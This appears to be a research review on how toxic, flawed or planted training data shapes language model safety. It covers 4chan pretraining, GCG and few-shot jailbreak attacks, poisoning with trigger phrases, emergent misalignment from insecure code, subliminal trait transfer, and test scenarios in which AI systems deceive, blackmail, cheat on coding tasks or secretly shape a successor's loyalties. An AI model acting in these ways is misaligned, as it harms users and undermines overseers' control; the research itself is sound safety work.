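The paper doesn't explain why DPO benefited so much more than supervised fine-tuning. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses only answers to imitate. A model that already separates toxic from civil text may learn more from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these models.

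The 10% model is also an unrealistic guide to what happens when a developer stops filtering. Mendu and colleagues estimate that only a few percent of ordinary web pages are toxic, so the 5% model is closer. After DPO, it was less toxic than the clean model by 5.0 points on Toxigen and 9.8 on Real Toxicity Prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 0.9 and 1.8 points. To get the full effect seen in the 10% model, a developer would have to add toxic text deliberately.

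### Resistance to adversarial prompts

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic data made the models harder to attack. They used GCG, an automated method that relies on access to a model's internals to find text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 80% of attacks succeeded against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

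With 200 prompts, that last difference is weak evidence. Treating the two sets of attacks as independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

By this report's own calculation, the difference of 7.5 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors. If toxic data had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in eight.

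The comparison also used the strongest steering, which made the 4chan model much worse at predicting text. Its loss of 3.23 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 25 tokens, compared with 18 for the clean model's loss of 2.88. Some attacks may have failed because the 4chan model could no longer write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

### Other explanations for the benefit

The 4chan models trained on more text in total than the clean ones, about 11% more for the 10% model and about 28% more for the 25% model, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training.

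This is a real possibility, because how well steering works can depend on how long a model has trained. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li et al., 2025) tested steering towards six emotions on saved versions of a model called Crystal. Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger when prompted before this steering worked. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also remained harder to control.

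Even so, 11% more training seems unlikely to explain a 20-point difference on Toxigen after weak steering. The 4chan model was no better at predicting ordinary web text, and the benefit shrank once 4chan data exceeded 10% of the mix, even though training kept getting longer. Li and colleagues compared MMLU scores at equal token counts, and doing the same for toxicity after correction would settle whether the extra training explains the difference.

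A harder problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in more than its toxicity. Its posts are short, informal, conversational, and often about politics. A model trained on them might respond better to correction because it has learned more about conversation, or because it can tell forum posts from ordinary web pages. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion would be the obvious control. Without it, the experiment shows the effect of adding 4chan, but not that toxicity accounts for all of that effect.

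### Frequent concepts and clear directions

Research on factual knowledge gives independent support for the link between frequency and linear representation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of calculation lead from its representation of the musician, $s$, to its representation of the answer, $o$. For some relations, one simple formula approximates all of these layers for nearly every example:

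$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit the model's activations, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They then counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training data. Across 24 relations, the success of the edits correlated with these counts at 0.82. The formula worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It did not matter whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

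Although OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. This resembles the finding that Crystal could express anger before researchers could steer it.

The study is correlational and covers facts rather than behavior. Its thresholds also fit the 4chan results poorly. Even if toxic language made up only one token in 100,000 of C4, the clean model would have been trained on about 200,000 examples, far more than 4,000. Toxicity is a broad concept that takes many forms, so it may need many more examples than a single relation. Still, a simple threshold doesn't explain why the benefit kept growing until 4chan made up a tenth of the training text.

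Later studies have looked more directly at what makes a concept easy to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets of paired answers, where one answer in each pair shows a behaviour and the other does not. Steering worked better when the differences in activations between paired answers pointed in similar directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how easily a linear method could read a concept, and this measure predicted the effect of steering in five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

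Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a possible reason. For each of 38 datasets, they computed the average activations for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that did not. They used the difference between the two averages, $\mu$, to steer the model, and measured how well separated the two groups were:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\text{spread of the first group} + \text{spread of the second group}}$$

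Across six models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steering success. The researchers then created artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. There, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well $\mu$ matched the true direction, but a correlation of −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two features.

This suggests a different explanation of the 4chan result from the one Li and colleagues give. Toxic data may help mainly by separating toxic from civil text more clearly, which lets researchers find the right direction, and less by reducing that direction's overlap with others. The probes in the Olmo models measured this kind of separation. The artificial test doesn't directly refute Li and colleagues' explanation, though, because it measured the largest overlap among all features, not the overlap of the feature being steered.

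The artificial data also made the direction easier to find than it would be in practice. Its other features were random and unrelated to the concept, so they averaged out, much as random label errors do. Real toxic sentences also differ systematically from civil ones in topic, slang and length, and averaging over more examples doesn't remove these differences from the estimated direction. Overlap between concepts that occur together could therefore matter more in real models.

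### Safe data and fragile safety training

No direct replication of the Olmo experiment seems to exist. The closest independent comparison is in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Maini, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They gave every model the same post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, and almost no attacks succeeded afterward. They then tested how durable the refusals were by fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This kind of fine-tuning is known to weaken safety training even though the data is harmless.

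After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on all the text and 43.8% of the time against the model pretrained only on text with a safety score of 0. Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because its pretraining text contained none. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that removing bad text can make later correction less effective, here with a different dataset, a different kind of harm and ordinary post-training. But a difference of five percentage points is modest, and Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text also reduces a model's factual knowledge, which may have contributed to the difference.

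Their next result weakens the case for leaving toxic text unchanged. They had another model rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 to explain the harmful material and its risks. Adding these versions to the safest text lowered the attack success rate to 33.6%, a better result than training on the original pages. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. A model may therefore need to learn about harmful material without needing to imitate it.

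Other researchers have drawn similar lessons from these models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites them to argue that adding descriptions of good behaviour does more than filtering out bad examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) ran its own attacks on the toxicity-filtered version and concluded that filtering gives little lasting protection against behaviour that requires no precise knowledge.

4chan posts can also be rewritten. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove the toxicity from pairs of messages in 100,000 discussions on the forum's politics board, while trying to keep any useful facts. Pretraining one model on such rewritten posts and another on the originals would test whether easier detoxification depends on the insults or on the rest of the posts' content.

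## Tests of the same claim on AI misconduct and unsafe images

If training on toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify, then training on accounts of AI misconduct might make misconduct easier to train out of a model, and training on unsafe images might make an image generator easier to correct. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but some experiments measured only how a model behaves before correction.

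### Documents about misbehaving AI

Science fiction and safety research on the web contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training on such descriptions makes a model more likely to misbehave. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by midtraining, a final stretch of pretraining on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

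The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed every document that a keyword filter linked to AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced those documents with repeats of other pages. For two more models, they added invented research papers, news articles, film summaries and similar documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1% of the training text. The AI misbehaves in one model's documents and behaves well in the other's.

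The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a short scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the new system loyal to the old one's values. The researchers had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the questions, so the training closely matched that part of the test. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

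On the matched questions, the base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered the rate to 30.9%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 50.8%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9.2%. On the textbook questions, the documents about misbehaving AI made almost no difference (40.1% against 39.6%), while those about well-behaved AI cut the rate to 5.9%.

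The effect of filtering is hard to interpret because the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as unfavourable discussion. On a separate personality test, the answers of the model trained on the filtered data stayed close to chance, so it may have learned little about how AI systems behave, whether well or badly.

### What post-training changed

The researchers then post-trained every model the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. They also trained models that saw the invented documents only during midtraining, or only in a billion extra tokens after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the matched questions. The last column is the better comparison with the base models, because the researchers also told the base models that they were an AI.

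| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| Misbehaving AI added after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |
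| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI added after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |

The model that saw documents about misbehaving AI throughout its training ended up better than the model trained on ordinary web text, including on the textbook questions (19.0% against 29.2%). Post-training lowered its rate by 24 percentage points, the ordinary model's by about 4 and the filtered model's not at all (last column). The researchers suggest that, as in the 4chan experiments, early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

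The models that saw the same kind of documents late in training complicate this explanation. Post-training lowered their rates by 20 and 26 points, about as much as it did for the model that saw them throughout. But they had started much higher and finished worse than the ordinary model, so bad data can leave a model worse off even when it makes the model more responsive to correction.

Timing seems to have mattered more than quantity, since the late models saw only about 500 million tokens of these documents, while the model with documents throughout saw 5.5 billion. Part of the difference also arose before post-training. The latter model's misalignment rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misbehaving AI had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this drop, and no obvious error in their set-up accounts for it.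 Preference training and safety examples did not cause it, so the later improvement may not be specific to them either.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers trained only one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Their standard errors, mostly one or two points, cover changes in the wording of the questions but not chance differences between training runs. The post-training safety examples also concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking, so it is harder to explain why they would correct the behaviour in the test.

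The ordinary model also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. The test presented each pair of actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score 50% whatever it had learned about AI. This bias could explain some of the ordinary model's disadvantage. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting misaligned in a real task with tools.

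The evidence for adding good examples is stronger. After post-training, the model's rate was 13.2% with added documents about well-behaved AI and 15.6% when ordinary text about AI was also filtered out, so the filter did not help. With the prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the filter helped slightly, lowering the rate from 9.3% to 7.3%. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers misconduct and rejects it, so they also teach the model about misconduct.

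However, good examples had to be relevant. The researchers also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices. Those documents lowered scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points on average.

How long the benefit lasts depends on later training. After another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models kept roughly the misconduct rates they had after post-training. An earlier summary of the project reported instead that harmless fine-tuning moved models back towards their rates before post-training. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models misbehave well beyond those subjects, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection.

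### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about misbehaving AI and another on the same amount of text about well-behaved AI. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and related questions, but gave them no safety training.

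On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first study and tended to fade during reasoning training. On tests with more realistic conversations, both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the third. The copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI in a test of concern for human well-being, but worse in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that reward cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

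OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This would fit the 4chan result, but the third copy was not trained on anything in place of the missing documents. A copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would show whether the effect came from the documents' content or just from the extra training. OpenAI also warns that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without making them safer in use.

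The result weakens both the hope and the worry raised by the first study. Good and bad documents both had little lasting effect on a stronger model once it had gone through reasoning training, at least when added in this amount and at this stage of training.

### Filtering, rewriting and refusals

Maini and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, was closer to ordinary safety filtering. Training only on the safest pages left a model slightly more open to attack after harmless mathematics training, but adding rewritten pages, refusals and moral essays made it much more resistant.

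The rewriting kept the facts but changed who was speaking and why. One original page was a web listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong. The researchers made the refusal dialogues from the most harmful pages, whose content they did not try to keep.

Maini and colleagues' figures show that the rewritten pages added the most (10.2 points) and the moral essays the least (5.1 points), although the researchers credit the essays with the largest gain. They added the ingredients one after another, so the figures also don't show what refusals or essays would achieve alone.

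The improvement also appeared before post-training. In a test that asked base models to continue harmful text, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against an ordinary model and 11% of the time against one trained on the full set of safety data. Safety training then brought both rates close to zero, so a developer who tested only the finished assistant would have missed the difference. It reappeared after the mathematics training.

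*Deep Ignorance*, a paper by another group, tested attacks on two of these models, one pretrained on everything and one on filtered text. It applied several defences to each and measured compliance with 250 harmful requests. Attacks that fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers were slightly less effective, on average, against the filtered versions. But those versions were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models did equally well on tests of general ability, so a loss of competence doesn't explain the difference.

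The retest's results differ from those of Maini and colleagues only on whether filtering makes fine-tuning attacks slightly easier or slightly harder. The studies used different kinds of fine-tuning, and both used small models. A post-training defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful material, protected both models much better.

### When to add safety data

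Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the start of pretraining, while Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They introduced rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never.

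With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those given safety data starting 20% or 60% of the way through training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After post-training, starting the safety data in the middle again gave the best results, and after mathematics training, starting it at about 20% was best. The starting point made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted GCG, the automated attack used on the 4chan models, unless they also used a decoding method that steers away from text associated with warning labels.

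That decoding method did best on the ordinary safety tests when models had trained on the safety data, including the labels, from the start. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in those models. The clearer internal distinction helped a method that used it directly, even though it did not make the models' ordinary output the safest. This is consistent with the 4chan steering results.

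Leaving out harmful subjects also seems to have reduced the models' knowledge somewhat. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with safety data from the start. Their averages over seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

Starting earlier also meant using more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But they compared only a few starting points, and they measured the reported variation in attack rates by sampling the same models repeatedly, not by pretraining them again.

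In the experiments on AI misconduct, documents about well-behaved AI were nearly as effective when added only in the last 1% of base-model training as when included throughout. Bad material did the most lasting damage when it appeared late in training, which is a reason to check midtraining data more carefully than the web text that comes before it.

### Unsafe answers from safe data

A model may also infer harmful answers from harmless pages. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an artificial world with invented facts about which drugs cause which effects. A sentence saying that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since a patient might need the warning. An answer to the question of how to cause heart failure counted as unsafe, although it contains the same fact in reverse.

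The researchers pretrained small models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such sentences, then trained them to refuse unsafe requests. Even after all the unsafe sentences were removed from pretraining, the model gave the harmful information 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

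Rewriting the unsafe sentences as warnings did worse than removing them, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. The danger in this experiment's world lies in a fact about a drug, which would explain the apparent contradiction with Maini and colleagues. A warning that names the drug and its effect still teaches that fact, whereas a warning can discourage insults or compliance without revealing dangerous information. The models had only 135 million parameters and the researchers decided what counted as unsafe, so the percentages don't carry over to real filters. The experiment does show that a safe page and an unsafe answer can depend on the same knowledge.

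### Unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found a similar limit in image generators. They trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about eight million images each, changing only the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe for violence, nudity, weapons or other listed content. They generated 10,000 images from each model, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to draw out unsafe images.

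| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but only for adversarial prompts. For harmless prompts, the rate of unsafe output was about 1% in every model, which the researchers attribute to classifier errors. The overall figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts and would be much lower in everyday use.

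The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of a model's output was unsafe when it was trained on eight million images, and 26.2% when it was trained on one million. The training data had the strongest effect on sexual content and nudity. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend, perhaps because they depend more on the meaning of a scene than on knowing what a particular thing looks like. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

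Even the model trained without any labelled unsafe images produced them for 18.3% of adversarial prompts. Filter mistakes explain only a little of this. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, the overall rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. They suspect that the generator can combine parts of safe images into an unsafe one, much as the language models in the artificial drug world could reverse a safe fact.

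Later training also reduced the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned the models on attractive images that all four classifiers rated as entirely safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, and at this scale it rose most in the cleanest one, from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the one with 9.6% unsafe images, but the gap narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. One explanation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, including at producing unsafe images.

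None of this contradicts the claim that bad data can make a model easier to correct. The main results describe uncorrected output, and before correction the 4chan model was also worse than the clean one. The fine-tuning was meant to make images more attractive and did not train the models to refuse or avoid unsafe requests, so it was not a correction. A direct test would apply the same steering or preference training to the cleanest and the most contaminated generators, then compare their unsafe output at equal image quality.

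The closest thing to such a test is a change to the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers for the image generator. The researchers compared CLIP, a common encoder, with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to suppress unsafe concepts. SafeCLIP lowered unsafe output from 14.7% to 9.6% for generators trained without unsafe images, and from 18.5% to 13.0% for those trained with 1.2% unsafe images. The two reductions were about the same size, and the generators trained on cleaner data still produced less unsafe output. But each generator was trained with its encoder from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a generator would respond to correction after training. The 1.2% share is also far below the share at which 4chan text helped most.

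## When a small amount of flawed data does harm

Flawed data does little harm when its errors cancel out, when the model can distinguish it from useful text, or when enough good data outweighs it. Raw web text often meets at least one of these conditions. Fine-tuning data may meet none of them, because a few thousand examples can all have the same flaw. Pretraining data can also fail to meet them if someone has planted documents in it.

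### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found such a failure by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unlabelled security hole. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o, when asked about an unwanted husband, suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

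The researchers also ran several control experiments, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* summarises. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the insecure answers with the requests changed to ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. The insecure code was therefore not enough on its own to cause misalignment, and it also mattered that the assistant gave people the code without telling them it was unsafe.

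A third comparison used a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests more often than the jailbroken one but also gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often. Misalignment also depended on variety in the training data, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of it.

Random errors average out because they differ from one another, but here every example had the same kind of fault. The harm also spread well beyond code. Greater capacity helps a model ignore junk data, but it did not prevent the harm here. GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less than the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when asked for code. However, later researchers found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

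### How much bad data it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. They then varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000 answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were bad.

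Those thresholds come from ordinary test questions. The researchers had identified a feature inside the model that normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. This feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

Mixing good data with flawed data may hide the harm the flawed data does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. With this instruction, models trained on only 20% insecure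 code gave misaligned answers 22.3% (GPT-4o) and 31.2% (GPT-4.1) of the time. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

The same pattern appeared with recipes. One version of GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which 20%, all for fish, contained a poisonous ingredient. It answered ordinary questions safely, but when the prompt said the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

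A model can tolerate junk text by learning to treat it separately. In these experiments, the models seem to have done the same with bad conduct, so they behaved well until something in the prompt resembled the bad examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that adding unrelated chat data to bad advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and that the subject of the advice mattered far more.

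Later training on good data has similar limits. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could still misbehave in response to coding cues after training on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Secure code may repair a model more thoroughly than chat does. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code afterwards than the one repaired with health advice.

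### Disputed explanations

An early replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposed that fine-tuning had only broken the controls added in post-training, leaving a plain text predictor. The comparison with the jailbroken model counts against this, as does an experiment by Wang and colleagues on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version had no such controls to lose and showed no broad misalignment at first, but training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training.

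Wang and colleagues argue instead that the model learned many personas from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious personas because they make such answers more probable. Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Steering GPT-4o towards a feature for a toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from that feature suppressed the misbehaviour.

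Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these features. They repeated the analysis on four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Stories about villains therefore appear to be much less harmful as training data than examples of an assistant behaving like a villain. However, the experiment didn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written phrasing.

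Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad conduct spreads to prompts that the model already represents as similar to the training data, a competing explanation that doesn't involve a persona. They used the original model's activations to measure the distance between 822 chat prompts and the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for a single prompt are probably less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before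 fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

Li and colleagues also tested whether there is a universal "misalignment direction". In one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The same content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice.

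This is good evidence against a single evil persona, but there could still be several. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and that insecure code produced the most unusual mixture. Steering these features shows that they can cause misbehaviour, and distance helps predict which prompts will trigger it.

Two measurement problems make the dispute harder to settle. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared training on four kinds of bad data with training on four harmless kinds. On one measure of internal change, the harmless mixture produced 90% of the shift, so much of what looks like a sign of misalignment may come from variety in the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates for the same answers change substantially depending on the judge or threshold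 used. The figures of 25% and 75% are therefore rough guides at best.

### Planted documents

Diluting bad data with good data weakens emergent misalignment, at least on standard tests, but it does not weaken some planted behaviours. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model a small, fixed number of documents meant to implant one narrow behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. A few hundred documents were enough to implant it at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up less than two in every million of the largest model's training tokens.

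The researchers found the same pattern when they implanted behaviours during fine-tuning. They tracked one behaviour over time and found that further training on clean text weakened it, though the speed varied between experiments.

Friedrich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about unsafe images, where the proportion mattered more than the number. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, a generator trained on one million images produced unsafe output 21.5% of the time. Another trained on eight million, with eight times as many unsafe examples, did so 20.6% of the time. Doubling the length of training with the unsafe share fixed at 0.6% also made almost no difference.

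The two findings are compatible if what counts is the share of bad examples in the situation where the behaviour appears. Suppose $n$ planted documents show a behaviour after a certain phrase, and $m$ ordinary documents contain the phrase without the behaviour. The share of bad examples among documents with the phrase is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

For a phrase that occurs nowhere else, $m$ is zero and the share is 100%, however much clean text the training data contains. Whether the model learns the pattern then depends only on whether $n$ is large enough. Unsafe images, however, show people, bodies and objects that also appear in safe ones. A larger collection contains more of these safe examples, so $m$ grows with it.

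Neither study tested this explanation directly. Souly and colleagues suggest another factor: larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. Their result covers only narrow behaviours tied to a trigger, so it does not show that a few hundred documents could change a large model's general character. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

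A reviewer could in principle find insecure code or an odd trigger phrase by reading the data, but could not find the flaw in the training sets from a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues of what they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. A "student" model, fine-tuned on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

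Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in GPT-4o, models from the GPT-4.1 family and a smaller Qwen model. They found that both harmless preferences and misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student. A toxicity filter would remove nothing from a list such as "845, 778, 982".

The student and teacher generally have to start from the same weights. In a smaller experiment described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), researchers trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs that had no task. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label, yet it picked up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

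Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, so that $\delta$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. If $\delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the starting model's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. Now let the student take one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

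$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

For example, take a model with two weights and one output, with $\delta = (3, -1)$ and $J = (1, 2)$. The student's step is proportional to $(1, 2)$. Its first weight moves towards the teacher's and its second moves away, but the overlap is still positive, at $3 - 2 = 1$ times the step size. The calculation doesn't use the subject of the input. If the student had started from different weights, it would have a different $J$, and the overlap could be negative.

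The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may not stay aligned with $\delta$, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from the digit experiment that the alignment lasts beyond the first step and contributes to the transfer. But the student may still move too little towards the teacher for its behaviour to change.

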